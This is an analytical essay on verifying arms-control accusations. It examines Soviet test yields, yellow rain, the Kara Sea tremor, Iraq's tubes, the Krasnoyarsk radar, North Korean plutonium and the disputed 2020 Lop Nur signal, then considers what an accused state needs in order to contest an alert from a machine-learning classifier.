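In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its main test site. The American team used CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about 10 metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. President Reagan had asked for this method because he considered seismic estimates inadequate.

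The first result was awkward for Washington. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. In a story headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said that the test complied with the limit, and it was probably right. CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 was compatible with a yield of 140. Soviet tests near the limit deserved the same allowance for measurement uncertainty.

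The September explosion at Semipalatinsk tested the seismic methods. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) applied calibration curves from earlier work to the explosion's surface and body waves and estimated its yield at 113 kilotons. By the two formulas above, an explosion of that size at Semipalatinsk would have produced P waves as large as those from an explosion of about 360 kilotons in Nevada.

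The experiment showed that the two countries could calibrate seismic estimates against measurements at the site. One explosion could not establish the yield of every earlier Soviet test, but because the rock had not changed, a better calibration also improved the estimates for past explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted beforehand that a government that had been cheating would have been unlikely to offer such a calibration.

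In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A seismic array in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of them, and the yields estimated from these waves all agreed with the published ones to within a factor of 1.3. Ringdal (1989) also concluded that the array could provide very accurate yields for tests at Semipalatinsk. The Soviets had privately given the US government the yields of five more tests, but it refused to release them even though the Soviets had agreed to their release.

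In its February 1990 compliance report, the Bush administration no longer described violations as likely. It wrote that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit, which left open whether they had done so or the evidence was wrong. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, charged that Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia were attacking people with toxins. Two official reports in 1982 listed some 400 alleged attacks. Many of the witnesses were refugees in Thailand from the Hmong, a highland people the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces in Laos. The refugees described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some handed in leaves and stones with yellow spots.

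The scientific case relied on trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding them in spots, vegetation, blood and urine from the alleged attacks, but not in control samples from elsewhere. US intelligence analysts concluded that somebody had sprayed them. The Soviet government flatly denied this (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987).

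Other laboratories could not confirm the toxins. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, report that a US Army laboratory analysed 251 environmental samples and found none. British government scientists found none in about 50 environmental and 20 medical samples, and Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The Minnesota laboratory's highest reading was 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2. The American and British laboratories tested portions of the same sample and found nothing, though they could have detected a few parts per million.

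Contamination is a plausible explanation, though nobody has proved it. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins for years, and traces on glassware can spoil an analysis at such low concentrations. The blood results were also hard to reconcile with the alleged attacks, because the refugees had given their samples weeks afterward. When US Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2, its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours.

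The control samples were the weakest part of the case. Tests at Minnesota found trichothecenes in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims, which would have been strong evidence of exposure if no control had tested positive. But a 1987 military intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 controls, or 16 per cent. If that count is right, a positive result was only about 2.4 times as likely in an alleged victim as in a control, which is weak evidence of exposure even assuming the two groups were otherwise comparable.

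In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample of the yellow spots under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries found the same in at least 100 other samples. US officials responded that the attackers had added pollen so that the poison would stay in people's lungs, and one intelligence analyst called it a "clever mixture".

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mix, even on a single leaf. A factory product would have been more uniform. Many grains were hollow, as pollen is after a bee digests it. Thomas Seeley, a biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots as bee faeces from their description.

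At the time, entomologists did not know whether Asian honeybees could produce anything resembling rain. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched a swarm near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more, while flying too high to be seen easily. A month later, a similar shower fell on two members of a US government team. Western investigators had learned in 1983 that villagers in China took a "yellow rain" for poison in 1976, and that scientists from Nanjing traced it to bees.

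The same US team re-examined the witness evidence. In 1979 an Army mission had interviewed only refugees whom its interpreters had selected as eyewitnesses, and its second question was where they had been when "it" happened. The later team questioned people again and looked for others who had been at the same place. One man who had reported seeing six deaths now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years in the area of most of the alleged attacks in Laos said he had never seen one, and nobody ever recovered a chemical munition.

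US military intelligence defended the charge by arguing that the toxins had broken down before other laboratories tested the samples, but Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment showing that this would happen in the storage conditions used. Military intelligence also argued that the attacks had largely stopped by the time the second team arrived. That is possible, but the team was also checking accounts of earlier attacks.

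Chester Mirocha, who ran the Minnesota analyses, objected in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* that the leaves containing toxins did not have the yellow spots, so the bees were irrelevant. If he was right, the toxin evidence did not come from the yellow substance that witnesses had identified as the poison. His objection also does not fit the sample with the highest reading, which contained pollen.

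Meselson and Robinson had been leading critics of the charge since the 1980s, so their account comes from one side of the dispute. Still, much of their best evidence comes from the US government's own laboratories and telegrams. The government never withdrew the accusation and was still repeating it in 1987. Some Hmong survivors also reject the bee explanation, as Eng Yang did on the American radio programme Radiolab in 2012. Bees cannot explain the deaths refugees described, but disease, shelling, smoke and hunger were all common in the war. Even if the evidence against toxin warfare is correct, the refugees may still have been attacked.

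### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty less than a year before. American officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and by the end of the month they were publicly voicing suspicion, telling reporters that the event had explosive characteristics, though they had made no formal finding.

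Satellites had recently detected activity at the test site, which seemed to fit with the tremor, an unusual event in a region with few earthquakes. Russia replied that it had not conducted a nuclear test and that the event was an undersea earthquake.

The first serious evidence against the American suspicion was the event's location. With data from enough stations, seismologists placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. In *Nature* that October, Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared recordings of the event and of the last Soviet nuclear test, at Novaya Zemlya in 1990, both from a station at Kevo in northern Finland. The test had produced strong P waves and weak S waves, whereas the 1997 event had produced much stronger S waves relative to its P waves, as an earthquake normally does. Norwegian seismologists also found a smaller tremor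 in about the same place some four hours later, which looked like an aftershock.

The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. In early November, less than three months after the event, it announced their conclusion that the tremor was not nuclear and had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. The panel would not say with certainty, from the seismic data alone, whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. It did not need to, since the location had already broken the link with the test site. (The American allegation about a 2020 test at Lop Nor, in China, concerns an even fainter signal at a site where the location is no help to the accused.)

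The satellite images had added much less to the case than they seemed to, because crews at a test site are often busy and treaty-compliant experiments also need preparation. To judge whether the activity was linked to the tremor, analysts would have needed to know how often they saw similar activity on days without one.

### Iraq's tubes and trucks

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Council on 5 February 2003.

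Part of the nuclear case rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy abroad. Most of the agencies believed the tubes were for rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said it wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The alloy was suitable for rotors, and Powell said the specifications were far stricter than the United States required for comparable rockets.

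The strongest technical objection came from within the US government. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories with the most centrifuge expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. They were narrow, and their walls were more than 3 millimetres thick, far thicker than centrifuge rotors need. Their dimensions matched those of a rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian design. Powell acknowledged the disagreement, but told the Council that most American experts thought the tubes were meant for centrifuges. That majority was based on a count of agencies, which concealed that the best-qualified experts disagreed.

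IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited the rocket factory, interviewed staff and examined design and purchasing records. Iraqi engineers had repeatedly tightened the specifications to improve the rocket's accuracy, and earlier tubes had corroded in storage, which helped explain the protective coating. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were intended for anything other than rockets. He added that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

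Powell also showed satellite images of bunkers at Taji, a military depot near Baghdad. He described a nearby truck as a decontamination vehicle and called it a sign that the bunkers held chemical weapons. In a later image, taken just as UN inspectors were arriving, the truck and other signs were gone. Powell presented this as evidence that Iraq had cleared the site.

The photographs showed a truck and a bunker, and the presence of chemical weapons was an inference. Before the speech, State Department analysts had warned that such vehicles could be water trucks, which are useful for fire safety when crews move conventional explosives. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Council on 14 February that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

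In 2005, a presidential commission on the intelligence failures, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found another error. Analysts had reported growing activity at suspected chemical sites in 2002, but the United States had also begun to photograph those sites more often, so some of the apparent increase may have come from the additional pictures. Extra pictures would raise the number of software alerts in the same way.

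The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited defences against missiles. Large early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a radar deep inside it might help guide a nationwide defence. In the early 1980s, American satellites photographed such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Podvig and Woolf (2019) report in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*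 that the United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and included it in its public compliance report the next year.

Analysts had to establish only what kind of radar it was, where it stood and which way it faced, and did not need to estimate its performance. Its location and orientation were visible from space, and the treaty made them decisive.

The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also proposed a definition of the country's periphery that would have included Krasnoyarsk. The first argument at least raised a factual question, but the building closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars. In 1987 the government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site.

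A wider American claim, that the radar was part of a missile defence, would have been much harder to support. The radar was unsuitable for directing missile interceptors, and an American press report of 1985 said that the CIA doubted it had that role. Podvig and Woolf explain that the Soviets chose the location mainly for convenience. The location was still illegal, even though the accusation suited the Reagan administration, which was defending its own plans for a missile shield that the treaty would not have allowed.

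In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. A confession by the accused government is unusually good evidence, but this one came only after Moscow had new leaders who wanted better relations.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not give the IAEA a list of its nuclear material until May 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Within months, the agency's samples suggested that this account was incomplete.

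Inspectors had wiped surfaces at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and sent the dust for analysis. One isotope in the dust, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, with half of it decaying in about 14.3 years. When chemists separate plutonium from used fuel, they also remove the americium, so the process starts again from zero. If t is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

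e^(0.0485 × t) − 1

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. Plutonium from a single operation should therefore have a single age, but the Yongbyon samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The agency also compared the plutonium with the liquid waste that North Korea said came from the same operation. Their isotopes should have matched but did not. American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and workers had apparently tried to disguise one of them. The chemistry and the images were very unlikely to share a source of error, and both suggested that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared.

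North Korea denied this, said the two sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and accused the agency of acting on American intelligence. The United States had supplied the images, but the agency had collected the dust samples itself.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in noncompliance and referred the matter to the Security Council.

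The finding held up on two points, that North Korea's declaration was wrong and that the country had blocked the inspections needed to correct it. The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because a smear of dust does not indicate the size of the batch it came from. American estimates that there was enough for one or two bombs also relied on assumptions about the reactor's operating history. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, did not settle the amount either, because the country had openly reprocessed more fuel by then.

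### What separated the sound charges from the unsound

| Case | Could others repeat the analysis? | Was the calibration shared or independently known? | Did independent kinds of evidence agree? | Did access follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test yields | Yes, with open seismic data, though the official formula was secret | Only from 1988 | No, surface waves gave lower yields | Yes, at both test sites |
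| Yellow rain | Yes, and other laboratories found no toxins | No, the laboratory published too little about its controls | No | To refugees, but not to the alleged attack sites |
| Kara Sea tremor | Yes, within weeks | Partly, through an earlier explosion recorded at the same station | No, the location contradicted the suspicion | No |
| Iraq | By UN inspectors, but hardly by the public | No, experts disagreed about what the tubes and trucks indicated | No | Yes, before the war |
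| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, for anyone with images of the site | Little was needed | Yes | Yes, in 1987 |
| North Korea | Yes, for laboratories with the samples | Yes, through known rates of radioactive decay | Yes | No, North Korea refused |

Six well-known cases are not enough to estimate how often technical accusations are right, but they help show which safeguards made a difference. Access for inspectors was not the decisive one. The charge against Iraq was wrong, and Iraq had admitted inspectors, whereas the charge against North Korea, which kept them out, was right. Access helps only if the accuser is willing to let the results count against the accusation. In early 2003, the inspectors' findings about the tubes were available before the invasion but did not change the American position.

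Repeatable analysis was more useful, but it did not guarantee a quick correction. In the Kara Sea case, open data and an outside panel resolved the matter in less than three months. The dispute over Soviet test yields took more than a decade, even though critics had better corrections available from the start. The CIA had not made a formal charge in 1997, whereas the Reagan administration had repeated its charge for years. That difference may matter as much as the quality of the data, and it is a good reason to have others repeat an analysis before a government makes a charge public.

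Different kinds of evidence also have to agree on the disputed point. At Taji, the photographs and the reports from human sources both seemed to indicate chemical weapons, but analysts interpreted the ambiguous trucks according to what they already believed. In North Korea, the age of the plutonium and the composition of the waste each contradicted a specific statement in the declaration, and neither result depended on anybody's opinion of the government.

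Both well-founded charges were also narrow. The United States could prove that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place without proving that it was part of a missile defence, and the IAEA could show that North Korea's declaration was false without knowing how much plutonium was missing. No such simple test was available for Russia's 9M729 missile, whose legality depended on its range. In the four failed cases, the accusers had to infer a violation from a proxy, such as a wave's amplitude or a parked truck, and they had not tested the link between the two.

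A trained classifier is more like the Nevada formula than the plutonium clock. Kong and colleagues found that a seismic classifier can lose accuracy in a region it was not trained on, whereas plutonium-241 decays at the same rate everywhere. The Nevada formula had only two fitted numbers, and seismologists could trace its error to hot rock and estimate a correction from other kinds of waves. A neural network with millions of fitted numbers can have the same kind of bias that no one can explain. Its users would then have to find the error by testing the model on known events in the accused country, as the two governments finally did at Semipalatinsk in 1988.

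## What does the dispute over China's alleged 2020 nuclear test show?

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the north-western region of Xinjiang. The public evidence is mainly one faint seismic signal recorded in Kazakhstan, which US officials classified as an explosion. They made the charge more than five years after the event and may hold unreleased intelligence. A charge based on a machine-learning classifier could easily have all the same features.

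### The charge and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed body in Geneva. He said that China had conducted a "yield-producing" test in 2020 and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He also said that China had hidden its activities by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large cavity to muffle the shock wave. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. A 2019 compliance report had said that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but had not concluded that they broke the treaty.

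*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, points out that international law obliges signatories such as China not to undermine the treaty's object and purpose, even though it is not in force.

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New*, 2026). He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which crews fire many charges in sequence. Six days later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion" based on comparisons with historic explosions and earthquakes (Associated Press, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*,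 2026). The seismic argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the charge that China definitely conducted a nuclear test.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that China's denial did not address the seismic events. As of 17 February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish institute PISM.

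### One explosion or two events

The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) made two statements that seem to conflict. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez quote its 6 February statement that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February, the day Yeaw gave the time of the alleged test, the CTBTO reported two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below its network's limit of about 500 tonnes, so it could not determine their cause.

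Osugi (2026) says in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the change is unexplained. The statements are compatible if the first meant only that nothing was recognisable as a nuclear test. But readers could easily take the first to mean that no test had taken place, and the network could not rule out an explosion that small.

Yeaw's description of a single explosion does not account for the second event. After the United States published its seismic trace, the seismologist Steven Gibbons wrote in a post, reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, that the trace contains an earlier signal. It arrives about 10 seconds before the one that US analysts had lined up with the first waves from known earthquakes, and it comes from a similar direction. The two signals are probably the CTBTO's two events.

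SWP offers an explanation that would support the charge, in which a nuclear explosion came first and its cavity then collapsed. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) says that such a sequence can cause closely spaced jolts, but that earthquakes can too.

The collapse theory is also hard to reconcile with the US analysis. If the first signal was the explosion, the analysts seem to have lined up the collapse with the earthquakes. In Tibi's study of North Korea, wave ratios separated a collapse from explosions but not clearly from earthquakes, so a collapse should not look like an explosion. Measuring the two events separately would be difficult in any case. Shear waves reach Makanchi more than a minute after compressional waves, so the wave trains of two events 12 seconds apart overlap.

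NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. Liang reports that NORSAR found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion. It cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single good station. An earthquake sends out stronger shear waves in some directions than in others, and one station may lie in a weak direction. Several stations on different sides of the event would reveal this. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the evidence was not conclusive and the event could have been natural.

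The 2020 event is hard to compare with past Chinese tests because those tests were much larger. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in wave amplitude, so even the smallest of these tests produced waves about 140 times as large as those of the 2020 event.

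Stronger events near the site are easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site. Recordings from central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of nuclear tests. Natural earthquakes therefore occur near Lop Nur, and a signal from that direction need not have come from a weapons tunnel.

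### Where the signal came from

The published readings also disagree about the location.

| Source | What it found | Location | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | One explosion | At or "right near" the test site | A nuclear test |
| CTBTO | Two very small events | Two points in the wider region | Cause unknown |
| NORSAR | A small signal | Lop Nur region, not tightly constrained | Can neither confirm nor refute a test |
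| Rodgers and Bermudez | No matching event in public databases | No visible change in one part of the test site | Inconclusive |
| SWP | An explosion, then probably a collapse | Beneath the test site | Inconclusive, but to be taken seriously |

The CTBTO placed the events near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. Osugi calculates that these points are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are about 59 kilometres apart. If the coordinates were exact, neither event would have happened at the test site, and the second could not have been the collapse of a cavity left by the first.

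The estimated locations are probably far from exact. The organisation gave no margins of error and said only that the events were "in the vicinity of" these points. With a single station, seismologists estimate the direction from how the waves cross its instruments, and the distance from the delay between compressional and shear waves. Makanchi is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, and at that range an error of one degree in direction moves the estimated location by about 13 kilometres. An error of four or five degrees could make two events at the same place appear 59 kilometres apart.

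In the Kara Sea case, many stations recorded the event, so its location about 130 kilometres from the Russian test site was reliable enough to dispel the suspicion. The CTBTO's coordinates for the 2020 event would help China in the same way if they were as reliable. They are not, so they neither clear China nor support SWP's statement that the event was beneath the test site. SWP also writes that national monitoring stations recorded the event. Data from those stations could narrow down the location, but the public analyses rely on the Makanchi station.

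A larger earthquake that day is unrelated to the allegation. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC 2020) lists a magnitude 4.2 event in northern Xinjiang at 10:38, 80 minutes after the disputed signal and at least 350 kilometres from either of the CTBTO's points.

### From a small explosion to a nuclear test

Even if the signal came from an explosion, its size does not show that the explosion was nuclear. The Semipalatinsk formula in the previous section converts a magnitude of 2.75 into about 5 tonnes, and the Nevada formula gives about 36. Both formulas are based on much larger explosions, so neither is reliable at this size. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports that Yeaw estimated 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion in direct contact with hard rock, or 5 tonnes of conventional explosive.

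Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the signal. The treaty does not ban chemical explosions. The charge requires the signal to have come from a nuclear explosion at the test site, but Wright added that nothing revealed about it was unique to explosions, to nuclear explosions or to the test site.

If the explosion was decoupled, its true yield would be much larger than its apparent yield. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that a cavity in salt had reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of up to 70, and estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for rock. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, although Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Applying the factors for rock would raise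 Yeaw's estimate from 10 tonnes to between 200 and 400 tonnes, and NORSAR's range to between 60 and 600 tonnes.

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the suspicion that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without muffling, the same signal indicates a yield of about 10 tonnes or less.

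Other evidence could resolve this circularity. Radioactive traces would be the most direct, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced any for this event. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This supports China's position only weakly, because Lop Nur is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible on the surface.

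Later images show new tunnels and tall drilling rigs at Lop Nur. The imagery analyst Renny Babiarz told Science that two recent shafts were "most likely" for yield-producing tests. This construction may be a good reason to worry about China's plans, but it hardly helps identify a signal from 2020. SWP notes that similar construction has taken place at the American and Russian test sites.

### How many small events would match by chance

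The signal was easy to miss. Rodgers and Bermudez searched several geological databases for 22 June and found no event at the site.

Seismologists can search for weaker signals with waveform cross-correlation. They take the recording of a known event as a template, slide it along new data and calculate a score for how closely the two wave shapes match at each moment. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score above a set threshold produces an automatic detection. Because the method uses the whole wave shape, it can find signals almost lost in noise. According to a 2020 report quoted by Liang, templates from known test sites may allow the monitoring network to detect explosions of a few tonnes or less.

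In 2026, reprocessing the network's data with this method produced 30 automatic events in three days, most of them during working hours. Analysts had not reviewed them, so some may be false. The timing suggests that many of the real ones were blasts from mines or construction, since earthquakes happen at all hours. The disputed signal arrived at 09:18 GMT, which is 17:18 in Beijing, so it could belong to the same pattern. An automatic detection at that time would add little to the case against China, because the CTBTO and NORSAR already agree that a signal arrived then.

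A match with other intelligence is weaker evidence when background events are more frequent. Suppose an informant had told the United States when the test would take place, and analysts then found a small event at that time. If background events occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−rt). The table assumes that there are ten background events a day and that a real test would certainly have produced a signal.

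| How precisely the informant gave the time | Chance of a background event in that period | Likelihood ratio of the match |
|---|---|---|
| The day | Over 99.9% | 1 |
| The hour | 34% | 3 |
| The minute | 0.7% | About 140 |

Finding a small event would be strong evidence if the informant named the minute, but it would not be evidence if the informant named only the day, since almost every day has one. A match during working hours is somewhat weaker evidence because the events cluster then. If all ten daily events fell within ten hours, a match to the hour would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and a match to the minute about 60.

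These figures count any small event as a match. The evidence would be stronger if analysts accepted only signals that looked like a single explosion, but how much stronger depends on how many background events also look like single explosions at Makanchi. US officials do not appear to have published that number, which could be fairly high if quarries near the site sometimes fire single charges.

The signal would be weaker evidence if analysts had found it by searching years of recordings for something suspicious. At ten events a day, they would have about 3,650 to search each year. If 1 in 1,000 happened to look as much like an explosion as this one, they would find three or four a year. As with Pollanen's lists of attributes, a match is weaker evidence when there were more chances to find one.

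### Undisclosed intelligence and the role of machine learning

It therefore matters a great deal whether the date came from intelligence or from the seismic data, but US officials have not said which. At Hudson, Yeaw mentioned "additional data" without describing it, and he declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

Ford, a former senior State Department official who once supervised DiNanno, finds the charge highly credible. He argues that officials must have other intelligence, because they also spoke of Chinese preparations and more than one test. Ford helped prepare the department's 2020 compliance report, which expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur and included more information in a classified annex. The department published that report in June 2020 but had drafted it before the alleged test, so it is not evidence about the signal.

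Ford is in a position to know what kinds of intelligence exist, but he supports small American nuclear tests and is not a neutral judge. His argument makes it more likely that the government has a stronger case than it has published. Other governments still cannot tell from his argument how strong that case is, or whether the intelligence pointed to 22 June before anybody looked at the seismic data.

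A search found no evidence that machine learning led to the charge, and only one source that suggested a connection. Dengler, a retired geology professor, writes that better algorithms for telling explosions from earthquakes may be one reason the event resurfaced, but she calls this a guess. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate instead that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret the old data.

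Yeaw's phrase about comparisons with historic explosions and earthquakes could describe a trained classifier, but it could equally describe a simple wave ratio or an analyst comparing recordings by eye. If a classifier was used, its analysis was subject to the same difficulties as that of the human experts, including a weak signal, a single station and few comparable explosions. The most useful test would measure how often it misclassifies ordinary small events recorded at Makanchi as single explosions.

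### What could still resolve the dispute

China probably has the most useful data. Paul Richards, who helped resolve the Kara Sea case, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely" have recordings that could settle the matter. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, but outsiders have little access to it. Stations closer to the event could fix its location and measure its waves from several directions.

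SWP treats the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation as a reason to take the accusation more seriously. A government with recordings that show no nuclear test has a motive to publish them, but China is secretive about Lop Nur in general. According to Associated Press, Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to the site as the United States permits in Nevada. SWP reports that China also declined an invitation to observe the American site. If China would have kept its data secret whether or not it had tested, its silence is little evidence either way.

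Yeaw told diplomats in February that he believed "more will be coming". Mukhatzhanova and Alvira found it unclear whether he meant more information from the United States or confirmation by others. No further public evidence about the signal seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The United States has, however, continued to work on detecting muffled, or decoupled, explosions. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to improve detection of such tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the government will use the data to validate scientific models and refine its detection algorithms.

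The experiment could show how a muffled explosion of known size appears on seismometers, which would make future assessments more reliable. Applying the results to China would require care, because the rock at Lop Nur may transmit waves differently, as the rock at Semipalatinsk did. Any reanalysis of the 2020 event would still depend on the same weak recording from Makanchi, unless China or another government releases more data.

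## What may an accused state demand to see, and can it be supplied?

Outside seismologists could dispute the American interpretation of the 2020 signal because the United States had published the Makanchi trace. If an accusation rests on a classifier's output, outsiders can dispute very little unless the accuser also releases the data and gives them a way to test the model.

Existing treaties give an accused state some rights, but they were written with physical evidence in mind. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may keep part of every sample, and at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. Under a standard IAEA safeguards agreement, the Board must give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, but this right is worth much less if the state cannot see the evidence it is answering. Neither text mentions software models.

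### What a state needs to contest an alert

| What the state asks for | What it might reveal | Why the accuser might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The raw data and a record of who handled them | A faulty sensor, an altered file or the wrong site | The data show what the satellite or sensor can detect |
| The exact model version and threshold | A score nobody can reproduce, or a threshold set after the event | A cheater could use a copy of the model to rehearse |
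| Error rates for cases like this one | How strong the alert is as evidence | Nobody may have measured them |
| Similar cases that the model did not mark | What the model is really responding to | Those cases concern other states |
| A chance to rerun the analysis | A result that changes when someone makes a trivial change to the data | Repeated runs show how to lower the score |

The accused state needs the original files and a list of the steps used to process them, because monitors rarely feed a model raw data. They filter seismic recordings and crop, align or sharpen images, and any of these steps can create the pattern that raises the model's score.

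Even without tampering, a rerun may not give exactly the same score. Different processors round intermediate results differently, so a network that gives a clip 80.1 on one machine might give it 79.9 on another. This rarely matters unless the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as these would if the threshold were 80.

Comparable cases could do the most damage to an accusation. Suppose the photo model marks a new cooling plant, and the accused state finds 40 plants of the same design in countries that nobody suspects. If the model marks 12 of them, its false-positive rate for such plants is about 30 per cent, not 1 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of the alert falls from 95 to about 3. If the 28 unmarked plants differ from the marked ones mainly in roof colour, the model is probably relying on roof colour.

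### What explanation methods provide

An accuser that will not hand over the model might instead offer an explanation of the model's output, produced by a method that tries to show which inputs or steps led to it. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and several popular methods have failed tests of faithfulness.

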